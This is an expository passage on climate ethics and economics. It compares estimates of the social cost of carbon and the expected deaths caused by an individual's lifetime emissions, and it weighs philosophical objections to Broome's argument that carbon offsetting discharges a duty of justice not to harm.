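The harm from air pollution has no money value yet. Climate change makes wildfires more common, and heat helps form ground-level ozone, which damages the lungs. *Incorporating Air Quality Health Impacts Into the Social Cost of Carbon* (2026) argues that many such effects belong in the total and that economists should start with wildfire smoke and ozone. Including them would probably raise the total, but nobody can say by how much.

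The $46 for the ocean and the $41 for labour should not simply be added to the $185 to make $272. The $46 comes from a model with different assumptions about the economy and the damage from warming, and might be larger or smaller in GIVE. The $41 came with a cut of $66 elsewhere, which the sum leaves out. The sum might also count some harm twice. Burke and colleagues' estimates already include lost work, since people who work less produce less income. Ozone is worst on hot days, so the statistics on heat deaths may already include some of the people it kills. A new kind of damage belongs in the total only after someone has added it to one consistent model and removed the overlaps.

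At the low end, *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* gives $66 per tonne for the 2023 version of DICE if climate policy stays on its baseline path. Agarwala and Tol use a much lower value, $7 per tonne of carbon (about $1.90 per tonne of CO2). They say their value is low mainly because they assume that countries become less vulnerable as they grow richer.

| Source | Dollars per tonne of CO2 | European, 560 tonnes | American, 1,276 tonnes |
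|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwala and Tol | $1.90 | $1,100 | $2,400 |
| DICE, 2023 version | $66 | $37,000 | $84,000 |
| RICE50+ with ocean damage | $97 | $54,000 | $124,000 |
| GIVE with lost labour and new crop estimates | $179 | $100,000 | $228,000 |
| Rennert and colleagues | $185 | $104,000 | $236,000 |
| EPA | $190 | $106,000 | $242,000 |
| Bilal and Känzig | over $1,200 | over $670,000 | over $1.5 million |

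The highest value is more than 600 times the lowest, so Rennert and colleagues' 90% range understates how much economists disagree. Their $185 is still the most useful central figure because they publish each part of it separately, so others can replace a part when better evidence appears, as Moore and colleagues did with crops.

### Why a poor person's death counts for less

Economists usually value deaths by what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. EPA's figure for the United States in 2020 is $10.05 million. For other countries, EPA assumes that people would pay the same share of their income as Americans, so a death in a country where the average income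 is a twentieth of America's counts for about $500,000.

Broome criticized EPA's method in 2024 because, given the gap in incomes, it implies that saving one Swiss life does as much good as saving 20 Bangladeshi lives. Bangladeshis would pay less for safety because they have less money and more urgent uses for it, which is no reason to think their lives are worth less. This way of valuing lives has a large effect on the total because three-quarters of the deaths in Bressler's 2025 model occur in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia.

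The same problem caused a political row in 1995. A report for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, suggested that the value of a statistical life was roughly proportional to a country's income. Governments of poor countries objected to the implication that one American life was worth about 20 Indian ones. After several months, the IPCC changed the summary but left the main text unchanged.

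EPA says its figures estimate what an average resident of each country would pay for safety, not the worth of anyone's life. It says it uses them because its cost-benefit analyses follow the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, which treats a change as an improvement if the people who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. Applying this test requires each person's own willingness to pay. EPA also quotes its scientific advisers, who warned that valuing safety at more than a poor group would pay for it could leave that group worse off.

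Broome replies that the criterion doesn't require anyone to pay the compensation. A rich man who dislikes seeing a poor man's shack from his window might be willing to pay enough to make the poor man glad to move somewhere worse. According to the criterion, moving the poor man without paying him would then be an improvement, though he would lose his home and the rich man would gain only a slightly nicer view. The economist Tibor Scitovsky also showed in 1941 that the criterion can rank each of two situations above the other.

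EPA doesn't apply willingness to pay consistently either. It gives every American life the same value, although rich Americans would pay more for safety than poor ones, as Bressler and Heal point out.

The advisers' warning is more persuasive, but it mainly applies when poor people pay for their own protection. If a government taxed villagers $500 each for a safety measure that they valued at $50, they would be worse off. When a rich emitter pays to cut emissions, the villagers lose nothing. They might still prefer to be given the money, which is a reason to consider other ways of helping them but not a reason to give their deaths less weight.

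### What distributional weights would change

A distributional weight counts a dollar lost by a poor person for more than a dollar lost by a rich one. A common formula is:

weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)^η

This η is the same as in the Ramsey formula. If the reference is Swiss income and η is 1, a dollar lost by a Bangladeshi with a twentieth of that income counts as $20. If η is 1.4, which Broome considers reasonable, the same dollar counts as $66.

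Economists who discount future harm because future people will be richer accept that a dollar matters less to someone with more money. There is no obvious reason to apply this idea between generations but not between people in Switzerland and Bangladesh. EPA could answer that it sets its discount rate to match market interest rates, so the rate describes behaviour and isn't a moral judgement. But that would also be a reason to rely on the rate less when deciding how much future victims matter.

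Broome would choose the weights so that a year of healthy life has the same value for everyone, and then apply the same weights to all other losses. Equalising only the value of lives would distort the comparison between safety and other goods. A poor family's safety would count 20 times as much as before, while its food and housing would count the same, so a policy could give the family protection from heat instead of things it needed more.

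The estimated harm from deaths can depend heavily on how lives are valued. Carleton and colleagues put it at $15 to $65 per tonne, depending on the scenario, when they valued lives by willingness to pay. EPA reports that the range rose to $46 to $144, two to three times as much, when they used one average value for the whole world. If the $90 for deaths in the estimate by Rennert and colleagues rose in the same proportion, their total would be roughly $295 to $370 per tonne, and an American's lifetime harm would be about $375,000 to $475,000. Weighting crop losses as well would probably raise these figures further, since agriculture matters most to the poor. Agarwala and Tol expect a fully weighted figure to be much larger than an unweighted one.

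A weighted total also depends on whose dollars serve as the unit. If η is 1, a $500 loss to a farmer with a twentieth of the average American's income is as bad as a $10,000 loss to the average American. That American would have to give up $10,000 to match the harm, but could compensate the farmer with $500. The unweighted $236,000 is therefore closer to the cost of compensating the victims of an American's lifetime emissions than to a measure of how badly those emissions hurt them.

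## What the estimates leave out and how wrong they may be

Published estimates of the harm from a lifetime's emissions leave out some effects. According to EPA's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Carbon and Other Greenhouse Gases* (2024), every estimate of the social cost of carbon is in practice a partial measure of the net damage. EPA (2023) also told its reviewers that its own values probably understate the harm from an extra tonne. Broome likewise thinks most of the errors make the estimates too low. If other people burn the fuel that one person saves, that would make the estimates too high, but Broome doesn't discuss this possibility.

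### Harms outside the models

Bressler's death counts exclude infectious disease, war, food shortages and flooding, because he found too few usable projections. Baldassare and colleagues omit storms, drought, rising seas and conflict, and call their results a likely lower bound.

These causes could matter as much as heat. The World Health Organization forecast about 250,000 extra deaths a year from climate change, but attributed only about 38,000 of those in 2030 to heat. Most of the others came from undernourishment, malaria and diarrhoea, which mainly kill children, so each death takes more years of life than a heat death usually does.

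Broome's figure of 4 hours per tonne probably leaves out less. Carleton and colleagues compared temperatures with deaths from all causes, so their results include people who die when hot weather spreads disease. The results would mostly leave out deaths from famines that follow failed harvests abroad and from floods caused by rising seas.

Researchers have begun to measure the harm from wildfire smoke. A 2025 study by Minghao Qiu and colleagues, summarised in the online database Climate Attribution, estimates that smoke could kill 1.9 million people in the United States between 2026 and 2055. Inside Climate News' *Smoke From Wildfires Caused by Climate Change Will Fuel Many More Premature Deaths* reports that the extra fires due to climate change could kill as many as 1.4 million people a year worldwide by the end of the century. Broome's *Climate Change and Population Ethics* uses the work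 of Carleton and colleagues to put deaths from heat and cold in 2100 at 1.5 million a year in a moderate scenario and 7 million in a pessimistic one. Smoke could therefore nearly double the death toll in the moderate scenario, or add a fifth to it in the pessimistic one.

At 3°C of warming, smoke would kill about 64,000 Americans a year, but it already killed about 40,000 a year in the 2010s, and limiting warming to 2°C would prevent only 8,900 of those deaths a year. An extra tonne does about $11 of harm through smoke deaths in the United States, or $14,000 for an American's 1,276 tonnes. This is 6% of the $236,000 based on Rennert and colleagues' estimate, but it excludes smoke deaths in every other country.

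Some losses are harder to price. EPA's draft estimate left out ocean acidification and damage to places of cultural or historical importance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Cost of Carbon Metric Still Omits Major Climate Damages*. The social cost of carbon also leaves out effects on animals, because animals don't buy anything and so no prices show what they value. Broome calls this a large omission. The size of these effects is unknown, and it is unclear whether they are good or bad overall, since warming will help some species and harm others.

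Burning fuel also produces fine particles that kill people nearby. Bressler leaves these deaths out too. They aren't climate harm, but someone deciding whether to drive has the same reason to care about them as about deaths from climate change.

### Deaths after 2100

Bressler's 2021 estimate and the one by Baldassare and colleagues stop at 2100, although some of the CO2 emitted today will stay in the air for millennia. Bressler's 2025 model runs to 2300, which doubles the estimated number of deaths compared with stopping after a century.

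Deaths after 2300 could matter even more. In the version of that model where rising incomes protect people, 10 million tonnes cause about 1,370 deaths by 2300, including about 4 a year over the last 175 years of that period. If 4 a year continued for another 700 years, that would add 2,800 deaths and raise the total for an American's lifetime emissions from 0.17 deaths to about 0.5.

Fewer people would die if, as Broome expects, people adapt once the planet stops warming. He points out that people already live everywhere from the tropics to the polar regions, and that death rates rise when temperatures depart from the local norm. If annual deaths halved every century after 2300, the later deaths would add only about 40% to the total, bringing it to roughly 0.25 deaths.

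But adaptation is likely to be slow and incomplete. In Carleton and colleagues' high-emissions projections, adaptation to the local climate prevents only about 30% of the deaths in 2100. Broome's argument is also stronger for heat than for sea level, which will keep rising for centuries after temperatures level off.

### A small chance of catastrophe

Climate change might destroy civilization or even the human species. Broome considers extinction very unlikely but thinks scientists can't rule out warming of five or ten degrees, or be sure that people would survive it. He compares the risk to that of a shipwreck. Few ships sink, but all ships should carry lifeboats because the consequences of having none would be so bad. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the possibility of catastrophe is the main reason for strong action on climate change.

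A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that emitting another 2 trillion tonnes of CO2, about 37 years of greenhouse gas emissions at the 2025 rate, would add 1 percentage point to the chance of human extinction. If each tonne adds equally to the risk, the expected deaths per tonne among 8 billion people are:

0.01 ÷ 2 trillion × 8 billion = 0.00004

For 1,276 tonnes, that adds 0.05 deaths to the 0.17 from heat and cold. Extinction would also prevent future lives. The table uses invented probabilities and Nolt's implied figure of 100 billion people over the next thousand years.

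| Added chance of extinction from 2 trillion tonnes | Expected deaths from 1,276 tonnes | Expected future lives prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 6 |

If the probability is 1%, the future lives prevented outnumber the deaths in most of the published estimates, but at 0.1% they add only modestly to the total harm. No historical record can show which probability is closer to the truth. The risk from an additional tonne could also exceed the average risk per tonne if the danger rises steeply with warming.

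Standard estimates of the social cost of carbon leave out the risk of human extinction because, as Broome says, economists have no adequate way to value a catastrophe. Rennert and colleagues do simulate some futures with unusually high warming, but they add up the damage as if society would keep functioning. Stating an assumed risk of extinction separately is more informative than adding it to their figure of $185 per ton of carbon dioxide, because the harm implied by that guess could easily exceed all the damage they estimated.

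### Who is born, and how many

Climate change and the policies to limit it also affect who is born. A carbon tax changes how much people travel, which changes who meets whom and which children they have. Broome (2024) imagines Sarah, who lives 150 years from now and suffers from climate change because people today let it continue. If they had cut their emissions, other people would have been born instead of her, so she can't complain that they denied her a better life. This is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous.

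Emissions affect which people are born, and this "non-identity problem" makes it harder to say whom an emitter has wronged. But it needn't change the total harm. Broome compares the lives that future people will have with the lives that other people would have had in their place. The problem also doesn't arise for people already alive, who will include many of those killed by heat over the next few decades, because heat mostly kills the old.

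Changes in the number of people are more troublesome. When a young person dies, the children she would have had, and all their descendants, never exist. Mass migration will also affect how many children people have. Broome doesn't predict whether climate change will raise or lower the number of people who ever live, but he expects a large effect, because nothing seems to return a population to its earlier path. If one person's emissions changed the number of births by 0.02 in each of 40 generations, the total would be 0.8 lives, nearly five times the 0.17 deaths from heat and cold.

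Many people would ignore this because they think adding a person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. Broome argues that this view is wrong. If adding Ann with a modest life and adding her with a happy life were each exactly as good as not adding her, then her modest life would be as good as her happy one, which is false.

Someone might answer that adding Ann is neither better nor worse than not adding her, but that the two are not equally good either. Broome replies by comparing three worlds.

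1. In the first world, Bob lives for 80 years and Ann doesn't exist.
2. The second world is the same except that Ann exists and has a modest life. On the view in question, it is no worse than the first.
3. In the third world, Bob lives for only 60 years, but Ann's life is so much better that this world is better than the second.

The third world is therefore no worse than the first. But the only differences between them are that, in the third, Bob loses 20 years of life and Ann exists. Ann's existence was supposed to be neutral, yet it has cancelled out Bob's loss. In the same way, a large change in population could cancel out all the deaths from climate change, so that climate change wouldn't be bad overall. Broome finds this absurd and concludes that extra lives must usually count as either good or bad.

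How good or bad climate change is overall depends on population ethics, the study of how to compare worlds with different numbers of people. When Bressler's 2021 model calculates harm in money, it includes a loss for lives that never begin, though discounting makes this a small part of the result. His estimate of 0.29 deaths doesn't depend on whether those lives count. Broome also suggests that people may have no moral responsibility for the size of the population, even if it makes the world better or worse. If so, an emitter could still be responsible for the deaths.

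### Whether a tonne avoided stays avoided

All the estimates of marginal harm hold other people's emissions fixed. In reality, someone who stops buying petrol very slightly lowers its price, which leads other people to buy more. Producers also respond to the lower price by extracting less. The result depends on which response is stronger:

share of the saving that lasts = producers' response ÷ (producers' response + other buyers' response)

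If a 1% fall in price makes producers extract 0.5% less fuel and other buyers use 0.5% more, half of one person's cut in fuel use lasts. If producers extract 0.2% less and other buyers use 0.6% more, only a quarter lasts. Avoiding an American's lifetime emissions would then prevent about 0.04 deaths from heat and cold, instead of the 0.17 it would prevent if the whole cut lasted. These percentages are assumptions, and the real responses differ between fuels and usually grow as people have more time to adjust.

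A cap on emissions can cancel out one person's reduction entirely. Under the European Union's emissions trading system, power stations need a permit for each tonne they emit. If a household uses less electricity, its supplier needs fewer permits and can sell the spare ones to a factory. If the number of permits is fixed, total emissions don't fall. A reserve in the system withdraws permits when too many go unused and cancels some of them, so part of the reduction may last. The system doesn't yet cover petrol or home heating.

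The philosopher Benjamin Hale argues that avoiding emissions may only delay them, so that the same harm happens ten years later. In *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?*, Hiller replies that slower warming gives people and other species more time to adapt. Early emissions may also set off feedbacks that release more carbon. Hiller accepts that emitting would be permissible, at least on consequentialist grounds, if it made no difference to the world's total emissions. But nobody can be sure that it makes no difference, so some expected harm remains.

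This reply shows that the expected harm is above zero, though it could still be much smaller than the estimates imply. But Broome thinks one person's restraint may also encourage a government to act, in which case avoiding one tonne of emissions could prevent more than one tonne in total.

### What holds across the methods

The finding that emissions do expected harm is fairly secure. The range of Bressler's estimate for heat and cold includes negative values, but hunger, floods and smoke all add to the total harm. Lower fuel prices and emissions caps can shrink the harm but can't turn it into a benefit. Only population effects, and perhaps effects on animals, seem able to make the total a net benefit, and even then climate change would still kill people.

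The rough size is less certain. For an average American's lifetime emissions, the central estimates by Bressler, Cullity and Parncutt lie between about 0.15 and 0.5 deaths. Their agreement is partly a coincidence, since they don't count the same deaths. If only a quarter of the saving lasts, Bressler's lower 2025 estimate falls to about 0.04. If people stay as vulnerable to heat as they are now, other causes kill as many people again, and deaths after 2300 triple the total, the estimate rises to 3:

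0.50 × 2 × 3 = 3 deaths

Even without a catastrophe, the plausible range therefore runs from a few hundredths of a death to about three. The estimates give fairly good support to a moral argument that requires only that the harm exceed a hundredth of a death (except for emissions under a fixed cap), but they are too uncertain to support one that depends on whether the figure is 0.1 or 0.3.

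## Broome's argument that offsetting discharges the duty not to harm

Broome believes that people in rich countries should cause no net emissions. This duty would be extremely demanding without offsets, but he thinks people can fulfil it by buying them for a few hundred dollars a year. An offset is a payment meant to remove as much greenhouse gas from the atmosphere as the buyer emits, or to prevent someone else from emitting that much. The argument requires only that a person's lifetime emissions do more than trivial harm.

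### Justice and goodness

Broome (2012), in *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, distinguishes duties of goodness from duties of justice. A duty of goodness is a duty to make the world better, which people owe to no one in particular. A duty of justice is one they owe to particular people, who have a right to have it fulfilled.

Doing the most good can conflict with not harming others. Suppose a surgeon kills a hospital visitor and uses the visitor's organs to save five patients. More people survive, but the surgeon acts wrongly because the visitor had a right not to be killed. Broome concludes that people have a duty not to harm others even for the sake of a greater good, which he classes as a duty of justice. The duty has exceptions, such as self-defence.

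Broome thinks that justice, not goodness, governs a private person's emissions, partly because cutting them is an inefficient way to do good. He cites a rough calculation by David Frame, in which the average person born in a rich country in 1950 emits about 800 tonnes of CO2 in a lifetime. This warms the atmosphere by about half a billionth of a degree and shortens other people's lives by some months in total. A year of emissions therefore shortens them by a day or two. A charity could use the few hundred dollars needed to offset that year to cure someone of tuberculosis and extend their life by years or decades. Anyone who only wanted to improve the world should therefore keep emitting and give the money to the charity. A large government has enough money to treat tuberculosis and cut emissions, so goodness requires it to do both.

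Broome's other reason is that the non-identity problem is a better excuse for a whole generation than for an individual. A generation's emissions change who is born so thoroughly that later people can't complain of being made worse off. Broome thinks one person's emissions change the identities of far fewer people.

### The argument in four premises

Broome's argument for offsetting has four premises.

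1. Your emissions harm other people.
2. Justice forbids you to harm people in this way.
3. If you offset all your emissions, you add no greenhouse gas to the atmosphere.
4. If you add no greenhouse gas, your emissions harm no one, and so you do no injustice by them.

Broome insists that offsetting avoids doing harm rather than compensating for it. He also considers compensation, but the victims are spread across the world and over centuries, so no emitter could pay each of them. Nobody knows how much to pay either. The economist William Nordhaus calculated that $7.40, invested at 5.5% a year, would be enough to make up for the harm from a tonne of CO2, but the $185 per tonne that Broome used a decade later is 25 times that figure. Someone who offsets needs to know only how many tonnes they have emitted, and Broome advises them to overestimate.

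### Whether emitting is an injustice

The philosopher Elizabeth Cripps (2016), in *On Climate Matters*, accepts for the sake of argument that a person's lifetime emissions destroy six months of healthy life. She doubts that this is the kind of harm that justice forbids, because the loss Broome describes is spread across so many victims that each loses a tiny fraction of a second. Broome answers that tiny harms add up, since some people are already dying from the combined emissions of billions. Cripps points out that he has added up what all emitters do to one victim and what one emitter does to all victims. Neither sum shows that any one emitter seriously harms any one person.

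Broome replied in 2016 that total harm is roughly proportional to total emissions. This is a good answer to someone who thinks one person's emissions make no difference, but Cripps had already granted that they do.

Broome's later argument from chaos suggests a better answer. On that view, emissions change which storms and heatwaves occur and make deadly ones slightly more likely, so a few people might lose decades of life, rather than everyone losing a fraction of a second. Suppose someone dropped a brick from a plane over a large country, with a 17% chance of killing a person on the ground. Each inhabitant's risk would be minute, but the act would still be seriously wrong. On Bressler's lower 2025 estimate, an American's lifetime emissions cause about as many expected deaths as the brick.

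Not every harm is unjust, and Broome admits that he can't say exactly where the boundary lies. Instead he lists seven features of the harm that rich people's emissions do:

- it results from something they do, not from a failure to help;
- it is serious;
- they do it knowingly;
- they don't compensate the victims;
- most of them emit for their own benefit;
- the victims do little harm to them in return, unlike drivers who delay one another in traffic;
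- they could easily avoid it.

This argument is persuasive for a weekend flight but less so for heating a home in winter. Broome seems to excuse very poor people who must burn fuel to survive, so Stefánsson suggests that the most charitable reading of the duty is that it covers only luxury emissions.

Cripps also argues that Broome's premises would make it unjust to have a child, because parents knowingly create someone who will emit and will probably have children who emit too. Parents could offset the child's own emissions. At Broome's offset price of $10 per tonne, 970 tonnes would cost about $9,700. Cripps replies that they could not do the same for all their descendants. The problem is less serious if the world stops emitting soon, but Cripps thinks parents can't take that for granted.

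The non-identity problem is more serious than Broome allowed in 2012. If a Sunday drive eventually changes the weather everywhere, as he argued in 2019, it also changes when people go out, whom they meet and when they conceive. After a few generations, a large share of the world's people might be people who would not have existed without that drive, and so could hardly claim it had made them worse off.

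The problem doesn't affect victims who are already alive. But about half of the deaths in Bressler's 2025 model come more than a century after the emission, so an emitter may owe a duty of justice to only a minority of the people harmed. For the rest, the duty to cut emissions would be one of goodness. The duty of justice to that minority is still enough for Broome's second premise, because it is unjust to endanger even some people for one's own pleasure.

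### The delay before an offset works

Premise 3 assumes that offsets do what their sellers promise. Even if they do, they usually take effect after the emission. A car's exhaust enters the air immediately, while a newly planted tree takes years to absorb as much carbon. Buyers often pay for trees that have already been planted, so their money helps only by encouraging more planting later. In the meantime, the air contains more CO2 than if they had not driven.

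The philosophers Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, estimate the harm done by the delay between emitting and offsetting. They assume that a lifetime's emissions, if not offset, would destroy six months of life over more than a thousand years, and that each offset takes effect a year late on average. The emissions then do about a thousandth of the harm, or four hours of lost life. By comparison, a person who drives for fifty years in the United States destroys about 80 hours of life among pedestrians under 20 alone, and most people think convenience justifies driving.

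Their calculation spreads the harm evenly over a thousand years, which probably understates the harm from the delay. In Bressler's lower 2025 projection, as many as 7 of about 1,370 deaths occur in a single year. A one-year delay would therefore leave up to a two-hundredth of the harm, or about 22 hours out of six months, and a 20-year delay would leave up to a tenth. A short delay therefore matters little, but someone relying on slow-growing trees would need to buy extra offsets or buy them well in advance.

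### Stefánsson's changed victims

Stefánsson objects mainly to premise 4. Suppose you go for a drive and buy an offset. For a while the air contains slightly more CO2, and because weather is chaotic, this affects which storms occur for decades afterwards. Your drive might cause a flood that kills Amina, and your offset might prevent a heatwave that would have killed Bruno. The total harm is the same as if you had stayed at home, but Amina had a right not to be harmed, and saving Bruno does not benefit her.

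The objection uses Broome's own view that duties of justice are owed to particular people, which is partly why he rejects compensation. If paying money to a large population doesn't compensate the particular people you harmed, it is unclear how protecting a different group could.

Stefánsson allows for rare exceptions. Suppose you are about to go for a Sunday drive, and your neighbour is about to drive the same route at the same speed in a similar car. If you pay him to stay at home, your drive puts roughly the same gas into the same air at the same time as his would have. Any harm that your payment prevents is then the same harm, to the same people, that your drive would otherwise have caused. Ordinary offsets don't work like this, because a wind farm on another continent doesn't undo the disturbance from your exhaust.

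The objection refutes the claim Broome made in *Climate Matters* that if you offset all your emissions, you do no harm to anyone through them. If the weather is as sensitive as he later argued, you may well harm someone despite offsetting. Broome helped Stefánsson formulate the objection.

### Changing who is harmed without adding risk

Broome replied to Stefánsson that a walk may also change which storms occur, but it is no more likely to harm people than to save them, and nobody thinks walking is unjust. Emitting and offsetting together is also no more likely to harm people than to save them, so it should be permissible too.

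Stefánsson replies that scientists have much stronger evidence that emissions cause harm than they have that a walk could cause harm, so we can be more confident that someone who emits and offsets will harm somebody. But as he concedes, we can also be more confident that this person will save somebody. The evidence suggests that emitting and offsetting together have larger effects than a walk, but not that those effects are worse on balance.

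Barry and Cullity (2021) treat offsetting as a question of imposed risk, and in their reply to Stefánsson they explain the idea with a lottery. Suppose someone is about to draw one of a hundred numbered balls from a bag to decide which of a hundred people will suffer a harm. Just before the draw, you shake the bag. This has a 99% chance of changing who will be harmed. But each person's risk is 1% both before and after you shake the bag, so you have imposed no risk on anyone.

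They also imagine people boating upstream of a town whose residents can fall ill from toxins in the river. Meg's motorboat releases a toxin, but she runs an extractor that removes the same amount. Peg rows, so she adds no toxin, though her oars stir up what is already there. Meg and Peg might each change who falls ill, but neither makes anyone more likely to fall ill. Greg drives a motorboat on Meg's river but runs his extractor in a different river. He increases the danger to one town and reduces it for another, and it is hard to see how the benefit to the second town could justify the risk to the first.

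Stefánsson thinks someone who emits and offsets is like Greg. Barry and Cullity think that person can be like Meg, and they seem to be right if the offset works quickly. CO2 mixes throughout the atmosphere, so if emitting a tonne in Sweden makes a kind of heatwave more likely somewhere, removing a tonne in Kenya makes it less likely there. When you act, you can't identify anyone who is put at greater risk by your emitting and offsetting together. If the offset takes effect only after a long delay, the emitter is more like Greg, because people alive before then face a slightly higher risk, while the benefit goes to people who live later.

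This reply depends on judging people by the information available to them, as we already do when we call someone reckless. A man who fires a gun in a crowded street acts recklessly even if a ballistics expert could have predicted that the bullet would miss everyone. Similarly, shaking the bag isn't reckless just because it turns out to be bad for the person who loses. Premise 4 needs only a small correction: if you add no greenhouse gas, you don't increase anyone's risk of climate harm.

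Elson also argues that shifting climate harms from some people to others need not be unjust, and that nobody can avoid doing it. *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* (2024) replies that the delay can increase the risks and that there is a case for treating not emitting as the default. *Carbon Offsetting* (2024) goes further, arguing that emitting and offsetting is never equivalent to not emitting, and concludes that people should offset but that avoiding emissions is better. Barry and Cullity could accept this, because they claim only that some forms of emitting and offsetting impose no risk, and allow that there may be other objections.

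### Bakshi's objection from chaos

Bakshi argues that Broome's views on chaos leave him unable to defend offsetting. Once a car's exhaust has disturbed the atmosphere, removing an equal amount of gas elsewhere creates a second disturbance, which may cause other storms, rather than reversing the first. In Bakshi's view, an offset could work only if it instantly removed the same molecules the car emitted, which is impossible.

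This is a good argument against the claim that people who offset harm no one, but it doesn't follow that an offset can't change the expected harm, as Bakshi also says. At Bressler's lower 2025 rate, emitting a tonne causes 0.000137 expected deaths, and removing a tonne at the same time prevents the same number, whichever molecules it contains. Both acts change how the weather unfolds, but their effects on the planet's temperature cancel out.

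Bakshi reports a similar reply from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who pointed out that offsetting might lower a person's overall expected harm and might also have good effects that would not otherwise occur. Bakshi answers that one could say the same about emitting. A drive might indeed do good, but it increases expected harm, whereas removing CO2 reduces it.

### Paying other people to emit less

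Broome mainly recommends offsets that pay for wind farms, or for efficient stoves that burn less wood, so that other people emit less. These offsets don't remove any gas from the air, as planting trees does. He prefers them because trees eventually die and release their carbon, so someone would have to keep replanting them forever. Barry and Cullity call preventing other people's emissions "forestalling" and removing gas "sequestering". They argue that sequestering can make it permissible to impose a risk but that forestalling usually can't.

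Brian Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, sets out the reasoning in a series of river cases. If a boater releases 100 units of toxin and extracts 100 units, the town is no worse off than if he had done neither, so he has done nothing wrong. But if the townspeople had already paid him to extract those 100 units, he owed them that work anyway and can't also count it as an offset for his own trip.

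In the controversial case, a boater's neighbour, Ned, is about to go boating without an extractor. The boater pays Ned to stay at home and then makes the trip himself. The river ends up with the same amount of toxin as if Ned had gone and the boater had stayed at home. Barry and Cullity think the boater still acts wrongly, because they compare the result with a river that neither man has polluted. Compared with that river, his trip adds one expected death from cancer.

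Stefánsson's neighbour example has the same structure as this case. Stefánsson regards paying the neighbour to stay at home as a rare kind of offset that protects the right people, whereas Barry and Cullity regard it as the kind that generally fails. Both objections count against Broome's preferred offsets, but for nearly opposite reasons.

Berkey thinks Barry and Cullity are only partly right. If no extractor exists, nobody may go boating, since a pleasant afternoon can't justify an expected death. A boater who paid Ned to stay at home would be replacing Ned's wrongful trip with his own. But suppose the boater could either run an extractor for $100 or pay Ned $100 to stay at home. On Barry and Cullity's view, running the extractor is permissible and paying Ned is wrong, though the cost and the danger to the town are the same. Berkey finds this implausible. The boater could have made a permissible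 trip by running the extractor, so he doesn't need Ned's bad intentions to justify going.

Ned also differs from many of the people whom offset buyers pay to emit less. He is about to endanger others for fun, whereas a poor family cooking over a wood fire does nothing wrong. Someone who buys the family a better stove therefore isn't taking over another person's wrongful act. This makes Broome's preventive offsets easier to defend than paying Ned, though the buyer can still go on emitting for pleasure.

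Cripps argues that anyone who accepts funding other people's use of green technology as an offset must also accept funding research to improve it, or persuading people and governments to cut emissions. She imagines someone who gives a talk that prompts twenty commuters to cycle to work, and then flies to the south of France with a clear conscience. She also suggests that paying to protect people from the effects of warming might count as an offset. Suppose you want to hold noisy parties every Friday. You could pay the students next door to cancel their louder Saturday parties, but soundproofing your walls seems at least as good for your neighbour.

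The case for research and persuasion is sound in principle if they cut expected emissions by at least as much as the person emits. They are much less certain to work, but so are some ordinary offsets, and Cripps suggests aiming for a larger reduction to allow for this. Protecting people from warming is more doubtful because, as Cripps recognises, the people protected may not be those whom the emissions harm. Soundproofing helps the neighbour who would hear the party, but a sea wall in Bangladesh doesn't protect a farmer in Niger from heat, so someone who paid for the wall would be like Greg.

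### Whether a better gift can replace the offset

Stefánsson calculates that $6,000 could offset an American's lifetime emissions, and that the same money could save at least one child's life if given to a malaria charity. Broome accepts that charities can do far more good than offsets, but says you should still offset. If you gave the money to charity instead, your emissions would be unjust, and morality doesn't normally let you commit an injustice to do greater good, just as it doesn't let a surgeon kill one person to save five patients.

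Stefánsson disagrees that offsetting fulfils the duty not to harm, because an offset neither protects nor compensates the victims of your emissions. He concludes that the main reason to buy one is that it does some good, and that a malaria charity does much more. He takes your emissions as given, so he compares offsetting them with giving to the charity instead.

Stefánsson answers the objection that people should fix what they break. Mending Beatrice's bicycle doesn't make up for breaking Abel's window, but Stefánsson says this is because you owe Abel a window. You owe nothing to the atmosphere, and an offset doesn't repair the body or home of the particular person your emissions have harmed.

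Another reply is that you also owe something to the people your offset protects, because your past emissions helped to endanger them. Stefánsson responds that a storm might have struck them even if you had never emitted anything. This is hard to reconcile with his own argument that small disturbances change the weather so thoroughly that an offset can't protect the original victims. If that is right, that particular storm would probably not have occurred without your earlier emissions.

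The best reply comes from Barry and Cullity's account of risk. Suppose a driver's worn-out brakes need a $300 repair. It would be wrong for her to keep driving and send the $300 to a malaria charity, even if this would save more life than the repair. Other road users have a claim against her that the children helped by the charity can't waive. If an offset removes the risk from her emissions, as the repair removes the risk from her car, a gift to the charity isn't an adequate substitute. Giving to the charity instead of offsetting would make her much more like Greg, since it would protect one group of people while leaving another exposed to the danger she created.

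Stefánsson partly anticipates this. He says that even if an offset removes the risk, each person's share of that risk is tiny, so the reason to remove it is weak and the good done by the charity outweighs that reason. But he also assumes that these tiny risks are morally significant, and in total they may amount to a sixth of a death. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) also argues, in reply to Stefánsson, that an offset can fulfil some of the duties an emitter owes to specific people, even if not all of them. That would be a stronger reason to offset than to give to a more effective charity.

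However, the difference in benefit is so large that some exceptions seem reasonable. For example, you may break a stranger's window to rescue a child from a fire. Broome himself says that someone who devotes all her resources to doing good has a good case for not offsetting. *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged* argues that reasons to remedy one's own wrongs can give way to doing more good elsewhere, especially when the people wronged are unjustly well off. But most victims of climate change are poor, so emitters can rarely claim that the people they harm are unjustly well off.

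The comparison with the window works only if there is no other way to save the child. Most rich people can afford both the offset and the donation. Barry and Cullity point out that such people can also enjoy themselves in a way that emits less and donate the money they save. This would remove most of the risk and save a life too, so the option of donating to the malaria charity is a better argument against taking the flight than against offsetting it.

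### Doing no injustice, or as little as possible

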